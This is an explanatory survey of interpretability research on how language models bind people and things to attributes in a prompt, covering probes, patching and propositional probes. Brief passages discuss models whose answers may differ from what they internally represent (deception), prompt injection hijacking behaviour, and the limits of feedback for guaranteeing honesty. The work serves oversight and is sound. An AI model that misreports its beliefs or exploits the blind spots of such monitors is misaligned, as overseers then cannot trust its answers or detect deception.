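# Reading and changing what a language model believes about particular people and things

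## What it means for a language model to hold a belief about an entity

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Many of its predictions depend on facts about particular people, places, organisations and objects, which researchers call entities. An attribute is anything that a text states or a model has learned about an entity, such as where a person lives or who founded a company. A model takes some links between entities and attributes from the text it is reading. It learned others in training and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. When a model's answers and actions consistently treat a link as true, researchers commonly say that the model believes it. The word "believes" does not imply consciousness here, and there is some dispute about what else it implies.

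### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, GPT reliably predicts "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). To write a longer answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

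Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. For the token at position i, layer l does the following:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention module adds and m is what its feed-forward module adds. The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector after the last layer. Because the components only add to the stream, the final vector is the original one plus everything the layers added, and a researcher can examine any single component's contribution.

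Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more content the head copies from the matching position. Without attention, information from a sentence about Bob at the start of a prompt could not reach a question about him at the end. The feed-forward module, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs often transform it and retrieve factual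 knowledge. The division is rough because large models tend to process the same information redundantly in several places.

The matrices are weights, and they are the same for every text. The vectors are activations, and the model computes them afresh each time.

### Prompt facts and stored facts

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris). The subject is the entity, and the relation and object together give its attribute. The same notation works for (Alice, lives in, France), although a model holds the two facts quite differently.

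Suppose a prompt reads "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." The link between Alice and France exists only in the activations the model computes for that text. The weights don't change, so in a new conversation without the prompt, the model can only guess where Alice lives. Alice's location is a prompt fact. The location of the Eiffel Tower is a stored fact, which the model learned in training and which is available in every conversation until someone changes the weights.

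Ordinary questions mix information from the prompt with knowledge stored in the model's weights. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tell a model that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand and ask which city he lives in. To answer, the model has to combine what the prompt says about Bob with the fact, stored in its weights, that Bangkok is Thailand's capital.

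The two kinds of fact can also conflict. A model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina stored as world champions, and a user who adds to the prompt that Spain beat Argentina wants the model to use the prompt. A user whose assistant opens a web page full of planted falsehoods wants it to rely on its stored facts instead. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studied such conflicts in 31 models with prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Over some 47,000 prompts about capitals, the models gave the stored answer about 30% of the time on average. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often. The further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant had no consistent effect. Across six kinds of fact, it made stored answers about 13 percentage points less common in the Qwen3 family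 and 21 points more common in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

Wording mattered more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer form with phrasings such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the rate of stored answers by as much as 95 points. A model therefore has no fixed tendency to answer from its stored fact or from the prompt, and one reply to one prompt is poor evidence of what its weights hold. Sometimes the weights don't hold the fact at all. Many of the smaller models, which seemed to follow the prompt faithfully on who wrote which book, could not name a single author when Fouilhé and colleagues asked the same questions without any false statement.

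### The binding problem

For facts stated in a prompt, the model also has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, a task called binding. From "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." a model could extract that the text mentions Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, and that people live in countries, and still be unable to say who lives where. The number of possible one-to-one pairings grows from two with two people and two countries to more than three million with ten of each.

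A model can't reliably match people to countries by how close they are in the text, because a passage may list all the people before any of the countries. Feng and Steinhardt include this case in their tests. Whatever links Bob to Thailand must be somewhere in the activations, because the pairing is new with each prompt and so can't be stored in the weights. Feng and Steinhardt trace the link to vectors they call binding IDs, which mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in human perception, where someone looking at a green square and a blue circle has to see the green as belonging to the square.

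### A working definition of belief

Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a context when it answers questions in accordance with that context, and that it is "confused" when its answers fit no context. They note in a footnote that this usage is only shorthand and assumes nothing about belief in the human sense. The definition is enough for experiments with two sentences and a handful of possible questions. It is weak for anything larger, because a model could answer the question an experimenter asked and contradict itself on the next.

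Stricter definitions require consistency. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tests whether a model's answer survives paraphrase of the question, whether changing one belief correctly changes the beliefs it entails, and whether unrelated beliefs stay the same. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) draws on philosophy to propose four criteria for counting something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation has to guide what the model does.

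Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether real models are consistent enough for the word "belief" to be useful. They took 500 cases in each of three areas. One was the party game Werewolf, where the unknown is whether a particular player is the werewolf. For each case, they gave the model sixteen requests, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet at stated odds. If a model has something like a degree of belief, a single number should be enough to predict its responses to a case. They therefore inferred a number between 0 and 1 for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

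For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and they held up on kinds of decision and subject areas that weren't used to fit them. Weaker models did much worse. Their decisions also shifted with the framing, and they often needed more confidence to act when the same choice was presented as a bet. As Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. The result does support the more modest practice of using a belief to predict behaviour, at least for strong models and one-off decisions.

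In their last experiment, they had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning text was in the model's context. A belief therefore depends partly on the weights, which are the same in every conversation, and partly on the text of the current conversation, much like the distinction between facts stored in the weights and facts given in the prompt.

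### Probes and patching

Behaviour is one source of evidence about a belief, and the activations are another. Researchers have two basic methods for examining them.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts information from a model's activations. To look for Alice's country, a researcher could write a thousand short texts, half placing Alice in France and half in Thailand. The researcher would run the model on each text and save the residual stream from some middle layer at the end of the text. The probe then learns a matrix W and an offset b so that g(Wh + b), where h is the saved vector and g turns scores into probabilities, gives the right country. If the probe also succeeds on texts it has not seen, the activations contain the information.

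Barez and colleagues list the ways a good probe score can mislead. The vector may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the target, such as a difference in wording between the two sets of texts. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer itself from partial information in the vector. A common safeguard against this last problem is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how far the real score exceeds the random one, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the information. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers also often take a low score to mean that the property is absent, when the probe may have been too weak to find it.

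Patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and observing the output. Feng and Steinhardt describe a procedure with four steps. In a simple case, the experimenter first runs the model on the text about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand and saves the activations. Second, they run it on a text in which someone lives in Italy. Third, they replace the first text's activations at the token "France" with those from "Italy", leaving the rest unchanged. Fourth, they prompt the model for the capital of the country where each person lives. If it still answers Paris for Alice, the activations at that token played no part in the answer. If it answers Rome for Alice and still answers Bangkok for Bob, those activations carried Alice's country and the model relied on them. The size of the effect is the change in some measure of the output, such as the probability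 of "Paris", after the swap.

So patching supports a causal claim, while a probe supports only a correlational one. But a swap may have no effect because the model used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere. Researchers can combine the two methods by patching only the part of a vector that the probe responds to. If the answers change accordingly, the model uses the information the probe found. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported an early result of this general kind. In two older models, BART and T5, a linear probe recovered each entity's current properties from the activations, and altering those activations predictably changed the text the models then generated.

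### Why overseers want to read beliefs and to change them

Can someone responsible for a model's conduct read such a belief, and can anyone change it?

Reading a model's beliefs matters because a wrong answer can have different causes. If Bob lives in Thailand and a model tells a user he lives in Paris, the model may have lost track of where Bob lives, or it may represent Thailand correctly and output something else. Only the second could count as deception, which, as Smolin and Wilder point out, means knowingly misleading someone. Calling an answer deceptive therefore requires some way to establish what the model believes. There is some evidence that models' answers can differ from what they represent. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) decoded statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from activations. The decoded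 statements stayed true to the prompt in three settings where the models' answers did not, including prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks a model's behaviour.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training a model with feedback on its behaviour cannot guarantee that it is honest. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurement of sunshine. Training could produce a system that reports its best estimate of everything, or one that reports whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. The two give equally good answers to every question the evaluators can judge correctly, so even perfect feedback cannot favour the honest one. Their answers differ only where the developers cannot check.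 Feedback may still produce honest models much of the time, but an overseer who sees only behaviour cannot be sure that a particular model is honest, which is a strong reason to examine its activations.

Changing beliefs matters because stored facts go out of date or were wrong to begin with, and a false one about a real person reaches every user of the model. A correction in the prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, and the experiments with capitals showed that the model may still answer from the stored fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, suggest that control over a model's factual beliefs could also be a powerful tool for safety, provided the model treats the new information as genuine knowledge rather than merely repeating it. Someone who corrects a model's belief about where Bob lives needs the model to use the new country when it plans Bob's journey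 home or works out his time zone, and to keep using it when a user insists on the old one. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training.

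## Finding out how a model links attributes to entities in its prompt

The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 work like tags. "Alice" and "France" share one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country with Bob's tag. Their experiments support this account well for prompts with two or three people. Longer prompts are harder to explain because models find the right attribute in several ways at once.

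### Testing for binding IDs

If the account is right, the only information in the activations at "France" that affects later answers is the country and the tag, neither of which is specific to Alice. A researcher should therefore be able to replace the country and leave the pairing intact. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30b by patching in the first country from another text. If Italy replaces France, it brings the tag of a first pair with it, so the model should put Alice in Italy and leave Bob where he was. The model did so, and patching names worked too. When they replaced both the name and the country of one pair, the model answered questions about the new person with the new country's capital, and gave every answer roughly equal probability when asked about the old person. They call the property that allows these replacements factorizability.

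In this test, the experimenter has to hold the activations at all later tokens of the text fixed. Otherwise the model would recompute them using the new country, and any of them could cause a changed answer. Feng and Steinhardt also found that a name's tag is stored partly at the token after the name, so they patched both tokens.

The account also predicts that the location of the tagged activations shouldn't matter, a property Feng and Steinhardt call position independence. LLaMA models encode position by rotating vectors inside each attention layer, not in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations for two names past each other, one token at a time, until they had traded places. If the model matched people to countries by location, its answers would have switched, but they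 barely changed. When the countries were moved instead, a country that moved later in the text became slightly more probable as an answer, whichever person the question was about. Because this shift didn't depend on the pairing, they treat it as a general bias and correct for it when scoring.

What does a tag consist of? The simplest possibility is a vector that the model adds to the content:

activation at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

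activation at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is a content vector for the particular person or country, b is a binding vector, and k is the number of the pair, counting from 0. Nobody can observe b by itself. But if the formula holds, subtracting the average activation of first countries from the average activation of second countries cancels the content and leaves the difference between the two tags:

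Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, and did the same for names. Then they swapped the tags. Adding Δ_A(1) to the first country and subtracting it from the second should make France look like the second pair's country, so that a question about Alice retrieves Thailand. They scored the answers against the original pairing:

| Tags changed | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
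|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two people's cities, so a model that could no longer match people to cities would get about 0.5. A score near zero means the model consistently gave each person the other's city. Swapping both sides restores the original match and the original answers. The random vectors disturb the activations just as much but don't change the answers, so the effect depends on the particular direction.

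LLaMA-30b is now an old model, but later researchers have reused the experimental design many times. The swapped pairing also affected further reasoning. In a harder task on LLaMA-65b, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for someone's favourite colour. Swapping only one side lowered accuracy from 0.73 and 0.79 to between 0.24 and 0.28, while swapping both brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77.

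The tags also work for entities and attributes other than people and countries. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from texts about where three people live, then added difference vectors estimated from various kinds of text. Vectors from the same kind of text restored accuracy to 0.88. Vectors from sentences that list all the people before any of the countries gave 0.87, those from texts about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from texts about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Short biographies gave only 0.47. Their attributes are whole sentences, so a method that changes one token is poorly suited to them. Random vectors gave 0.31, where guessing scores 0.33. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the swap worked better in larger models.

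They also found an exception. In a multiple-choice task, the prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review, and the model had to give the letter that matched the review. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this order, but Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, could. Feng and Steinhardt patched the last part of the word "Negative", and the space after it, from a text with the letters swapped. These tokens and their place in the order are the same in both texts, so the patch should have had no effect if the model used binding IDs, but it almost completely reversed which letter the model gave. Tulu-13b had apparently copied the letter itself onto the end of the option, a mechanism they call direct binding.

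### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

The swap shows that tags exist but reveals little about how they differ. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of the difference is order of mention. They gave Llama2-7B texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They looked for the directions along which the activations of the box letters varied most. In the middle layers, and clearly in layer 8, these activations lined up along one direction in the order the text had introduced the boxes.

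Moving the model's representation of Box Z one step along this direction changed its answer about the box's contents to the stone, and moving it two steps changed the answer to the map. Further steps produced the contents of later boxes, although sometimes a box was repeated or skipped because each place in the order covers a range of positions along the direction. Dai and colleagues call this information about order an ordering ID.

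This is compatible with position independence. The model computes that Box M came second as it processes the text, and writes that into the residual stream. Changing the vector's apparent location later doesn't alter that information. Dai and colleagues also argue that the direction tracks order rather than distance from the start of the text. To separate the two, they inserted filler words and repeated sentences, which shift a box's token position without changing its place in the order.

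A tag is useful only if the model can find it again. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this retrieval in stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink without seeing what the other does. The model is then asked what one character believes a container holds. In the researchers' description, which borrows terms from computer memory, the model makes two copies of some identifying information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model must produce the answer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses, finds the match and brings the payload forward. They call this operation a lookback.

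Answering a question about the drinks takes two lookbacks in a row. The model starts with the ordering IDs of the character and container in the question, and uses them as a pointer to retrieve the ordering ID of the right drink. It then uses the drink's ordering ID as a pointer to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues located these steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | Information | Token |
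|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Ordering IDs of the character and the container | The character and the container |
| 33–38 | Copies of those IDs as the address, with the drink's own ordering ID as the payload | The drink |
| 34–52 | The drink's ordering ID, now a pointer | The last token of the prompt |
| 52–56 | The model follows the pointer and fetches the word | The last token of the prompt |
| After 56 | The word for the drink | The last token of the prompt |

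The best evidence that the model handles a pointer before it handles a word comes from patching the last token. In one example, the correct answer to the original story was coffee. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, and its correct answer was tea. Patching the last token's vector from the second story into the original after layer 56 made the model output tea, as expected if the vector already contained the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it output beer, which was the correct answer to neither story. The patched vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

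Prakash and colleagues ran each test on 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, and repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. If a sentence adds that one character can see the other, the model seems to use a third lookback to extend what the first character knows. The model gives the sentence its own identifier in layers 10 to 23 and uses that identifier between layers 24 and 31. Because the stories had only two characters, they couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves.

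### Longer lists need more than order

A prompt with only two or three entity-attribute pairs is an easy test for ordering IDs, because nearly every item is first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of entities and found that order alone stops working in the middle of the list. They distinguish three ways a model could retrieve an attribute, and the following example shows how they differ.

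The original text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The answer is tea. In the other text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The answer there is pie. The experimenter takes the vector at the last token of this second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patches it into the run on the original text. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

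- If retrieval is positional, the vector specifies the second person on the list. In the original text that is Joe, so the model answers jam.
- If retrieval is lexical, the vector specifies the name in the question. Ann loves ale in the original text, so the model answers ale.
- If retrieval is reflexive, the vector contains a pointer to the answer's own token, "pie". Pie also appears in the original text, so the model answers pie, although there it belongs to Pete.

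Reflexive retrieval makes sense because attention only reaches earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store Tim's name at the token "tea", but it can't store "tea" at the token "Tim", which comes first. When asked who loves tea, the model therefore has no "Tim" token that records what he loves, and it needs another way to find his name. Accordingly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw mostly reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group and mostly lexical retrieval when it came last.

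They ran these tests on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2b with 20 groups, positional retrieval determined nearly all answers about the first and last groups, but only about 20% of answers about the middle ones. Many of the other answers about middle groups came from groups close to the one that position indicated. So position still narrowed the choice to a rough area, and the other two mechanisms selected the specific group.

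To check that three mechanisms are enough, they wrote down a score for each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R identify the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval would pick. The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add weight to a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights on 70% of 8,000 combinations of the three indices and tested the result on combinations left out of the fitting.

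The fitted formula's probability distribution had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2b's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For lists of this length, the earlier view, in which the positional mechanism alone points at exactly one group, scored 0.44. This was worse than assigning every group the same probability, which scored 0.50. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports part of this account with a separate method. It examined the query and key vectors of attention heads for texts with nine entities, found separate sets of directions for order and for the entity's identity, and intervened on each.

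Most real documents also have other text between the facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The balance between the mechanisms stayed the same at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may explain why models tend to miss information in the middle of a long prompt.

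### Several facts about each entity

Order of mention identifies an entity, but a text may state several things about it. Bob may have been born in one city and live in another, and a model answering a question about Bob has to pick the right one. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that models do this with something like a grid, which has a cell for each combination of entity and relation. One direction in the activations encodes which entity an attribute belongs to, and another encodes which relation connects them.

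They generated texts in five subject areas, such as people who were born in one city and now live in another, and numbered the entities and relations in the order they first appeared. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each attribute's entity number and relation number from the activations at that attribute. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the prediction worked best around layer 15 and needed only two to five directions. The activations formed a grid when plotted along the top two directions.

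The researchers moved attributes across the grid to test whether the model uses it. To answer a question such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", the model has to identify Perm as the city where Sean lives now and then find Jose's current city. As the researchers moved the activation of "Berlin" around the grid, the model's score for Berlin as the answer peaked inside the cell for Jose's current city and fell outside it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B.

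The relation number reflects a relation's meaning as well as a count, so similar relations get similar codes. When a text said that Bob worked as a coach, served as an editor, hated being a guard and disliked being a student, coach and editor lay close together in this space, and so did guard and student. This closeness could make similar relations easier to confuse.

A grid fitted to one subject area worked less well on others. Adding a fixed vector, the average difference between the two areas' activations, recovered much of the lost performance. An overseer could use this to adapt a grid to new material, but would need some labelled examples from that material to estimate the vector. Dai and colleagues also used the grid to identify which person an attribute belonged to, with an accuracy of 0.95 on pairings that fit a gender stereotype and 0.94 on pairings that went against one. They report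 that this outperforms the method behind the propositional probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt. However, a language model wrote much of their test material, and in a collection of real documents they found the signal only where the text resembled their training examples.

### When a fact changes partway through the text

Everything so far concerns facts that stay the same. Suppose a text says Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then says to swap the contents of R and S. A model could update its record immediately, so that Box R is linked to the sock. Or it could keep the old record, store the swap separately, and apply it only when asked what a box holds.

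Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that four Gemma and Llama models mostly apply the swap when they answer, rather than updating their whole record as soon as they read it. At two places, they replaced a model's activations with those from a text with a different arrangement. Replacing them at the full stop after the swap instruction mainly affected the answer about one box. Replacing them at the last token before the answer had a stronger effect that was more consistent across all three boxes. If the model had already updated its whole record after the swap, the earlier replacement should have worked as well as the later one. The information about the sock also reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, without passing through Box R.

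A few attention heads are mainly responsible for redirecting the question. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of the test questions, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads determines where the model attends. Oh and Demberg estimated binding vectors in the queries and keys of this group, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done in the residual stream. Changing the tag in the query moved the heads' attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for random vectors. Changing the tag in both the queries and the keys largely cancelled the effect.

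In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a large effect, changing the queries had almost none, and the two changes did not cancel each other out. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model families implement the same strategy differently. But the evidence for a Gemma pattern comes mostly from one model, because in Gemma3-12B changing the query moved attention in only 4% of cases, fewer than random vectors did.

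Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models gather the relevant events when a question arrives and do not keep a running record. They suggest this may be because pretraining does not encourage a model to learn information with no direct bearing on the task at hand. Because the old record stays in place, a monitor that reads the pairings straight after the swap sentence could wrongly tell an overseer that Box R contains the rabbit, even though the model goes on to answer correctly that it contains the sock.

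Oh and Demberg's tests used boxes named with letters, one-word objects and mostly a single swap. A model that writes out its reasoning could also write down the new arrangement and then retrieve it from that text.

### How many pairs a model can keep apart

Mechanisms that become less precise in the middle of a list should eventually fail as lists grow. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures the list length at which recall fails. Its prompts assign one-word tasks to K entities, sometimes add irrelevant text, and then ask for one entity's task. The paper defines K₅₀ as the number of entity-task pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its single-pair level to chance.

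Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew with the number of parameters N as

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about three quarters. The fit is moderate (R² = 0.73), and the uncertainty range for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters found thresholds from 3 pairs to 24, the most it could measure. Size explained less there. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs while their size grew 29-fold. Models trained with pre-2023 methods had a median of 3 and more recent ones a median of 16. But among the small models with detailed measurements, Ravulapalli and Chadha could find no effect of training method once they accounted for size, and only three of those were recent. All these models are tiny beside current frontier systems, so the absolute numbers say little about what the latter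 can handle.

Irrelevant text reduced recall at least as much as extra pairs did. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models recalled between 27% and 96% of the tasks. With 256 tokens of filler, all eight recalled between 10% and 31%, and models with a higher capacity were not reliably more robust to the filler. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that an entity's place in the list predicted individual mistakes to some extent in all seven models they examined. The overlap between its vector and those of other entities added almost nothing to the prediction.

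### How binding emerges in training

A model has binding IDs only if it learns them in training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which the network should continue with "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and the pairings changed every time. Li and Webb then exchanged the estimated binding vectors and measured how often the answer flipped to the other attribute.

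How often the answer flipped depended much more on the variety of the training data than on the architecture. The answer flipped in 100% of cases when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute, but in 44% when every token always had the same role. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. A plain multi-layer perceptron with no attention also reached 100%, which is surprising because attention seems well suited to the task.

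In a related task, continuing patterns like ABA or ABB, Li and Webb found that some networks answered almost perfectly on ordinary tests even though the swap barely affected them. These networks had learned which tokens usually fill which role. When the researchers reversed those roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed. Some networks with small vocabularies did learn the general mechanism, but only when training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off.

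Training also takes more steps as the number of pairs grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained transformers with 1 to 5 million parameters directly on their recall task. Among the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs required roughly four to six times as many steps.

### What an auditor must check

An auditor who wants to know which person a model associates with which attribute should first repeat the swap on that model, using prompts as long and varied as those it will process in use. The model should consistently switch to the other answer, because a fall to chance shows only that the intervention damaged something. Random vectors of the same length should have no effect, and the pairings the auditor didn't swap should stay the same. If the swap works on the first and last entities but not on those between them, reading tags alone will give wrong results for part of the text.

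It is also easy to mistake an answer for a pointer. If patching the last token makes a model output "pie", the vector may contain a pointer to pie or the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished the two by patching in vectors from a second text whose answer, "cod", appeared nowhere in the original. The vector from the layer just before retrieval did not produce "cod", because the original text had nothing for the pointer to point to. The vector from one layer later did, because it contained the word itself. A reader trained on that later layer would detect what the model is about to output but reveal little about how it had linked the entities.

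The choice of token to probe matters as much as the choice of layer. In "Alice lives in France", the activations at "Alice" can't contain France, because the model hasn't processed that word yet. As Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, those activations may still hold the tag that later leads to France. So if a probe finds no country at "Alice", that isn't evidence that the model failed to link Alice to France.

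Wrong answers need similar care. Ravulapalli and Chadha write recall as

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

where b is the chance of a lucky guess, s is the probability that the model still has the attribute and a is the probability that it can find it. A model that has kept every attribute and finds half of them produces exactly the same score as one that has kept half and finds all of those. Changing the activations can help tell the two apart. If a model says that Bob lives in Paris, and correcting the tag in its query makes it say Bangkok, then it still had Thailand and had looked in the wrong place.

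## Reading a model's beliefs about an entity from its activations

If a model records who lives where by tagging names and countries, reading those tags should show how the model interprets a prompt without questioning it. Feng and colleagues built a tool to do this for Tulu-2-13b, an assistant model derived from Llama 2. They call it a propositional probe because it outputs propositions, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

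### How a propositional probe works

Suppose the text is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The method has to identify the names and occupations in the activations and then match each person to the right occupation.

For the recognition, Feng and colleagues trained four domain probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. A domain probe has one vector for every value in its domain. The vector for "nurse" is the average activation for nurses minus the average over all occupations. At each token, the probe multiplies the activation Z by every vector u and applies a simple rule:

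P(Z) = the value i with the largest uᵢ · Z, if that product exceeds a threshold; otherwise nothing

In the example, the name probe returns Greg and Laura at the tokens for their names and nothing elsewhere. The occupation probe does the same for nurse and physicist. All four probes read layer 20 of the model's 40.

The method pairs names with occupations using a score that is high when two activations carry matching tags. For "nurse", it computes the score with Greg's token and with Laura's, and picks the name with the higher one. If the scores were 8 for Greg and 2 for Laura, it would output WorksAs(Greg, nurse). It then does the same for "physicist". The method can assume the relation is WorksAs because occupations appear in these texts only as somebody's job.

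### Finding the binding subspace

The difficult part is getting a score that responds to the tags and ignores the content. The swap experiments gave the difference between the first and second tags, but they didn't show how a name's tag relates to the matching tag on a country. Feng and colleagues assume that some matrix H connects them, so that b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large only when k and k′ are the same pair. They estimate H as follows:

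1. Take a text about two people and two countries, and estimate the difference between the two tags for names and for countries.
2. Add half of each difference to the first tag and subtract half from the second, so that the two tags meet at their midpoint. The model can no longer tell which country goes with which person, and gives the right one a probability of about 0.5.
3. Push the names apart again by adding a small vector x to the first and subtracting it from the second. Do the same to the countries with a vector y. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right answer over questions about both people. If the model matches tags along these directions, F rises above 0.5.
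4. Compute H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y), a matrix of second derivatives called a Hessian. For every pair of directions, it records how much pushing both at once changes F beyond the effect of pushing each alone.
5. Factor the matrix as H = USVᵀ, which ranks the directions by strength, and keep the top 50 out of 5,120.

These 50 directions are the binding subspace. The score for two activations, taken from layer 15, is

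d(Zₛ, Zₜ) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

It would be simpler to fit the subspace to labelled examples of matching pairs, but the subspace would then capture only the tags in those examples. Feng and colleagues tried Distributed Alignment Search, an established method of this type, on texts about two people. Its subspace let them swap the tags of the first and second people, but not those of the second and third. The subspace from the Hessian, which was also computed from texts about two people, worked for all three pairwise swaps.

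### What the probes recovered

Each test text states the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. Feng and colleagues generated the texts from templates, had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as short stories, and then had it translate the stories into Spanish. They trained the probes only on the templated texts.

They scored the output in two ways. Exact match is the share of texts for which the probe's set of propositions is exactly right. The Jaccard index gives partial credit. If A is the probe's set and B the true one, it is

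|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of propositions the sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. A probe that gets five facts right and gives Laura the wrong food has five shared propositions out of seven, a Jaccard index of 0.71. Its exact match for that text is zero.

For comparison, the researchers also asked the model about each fact directly:

| Text | Direct questions: exact match | Direct questions: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard |
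|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
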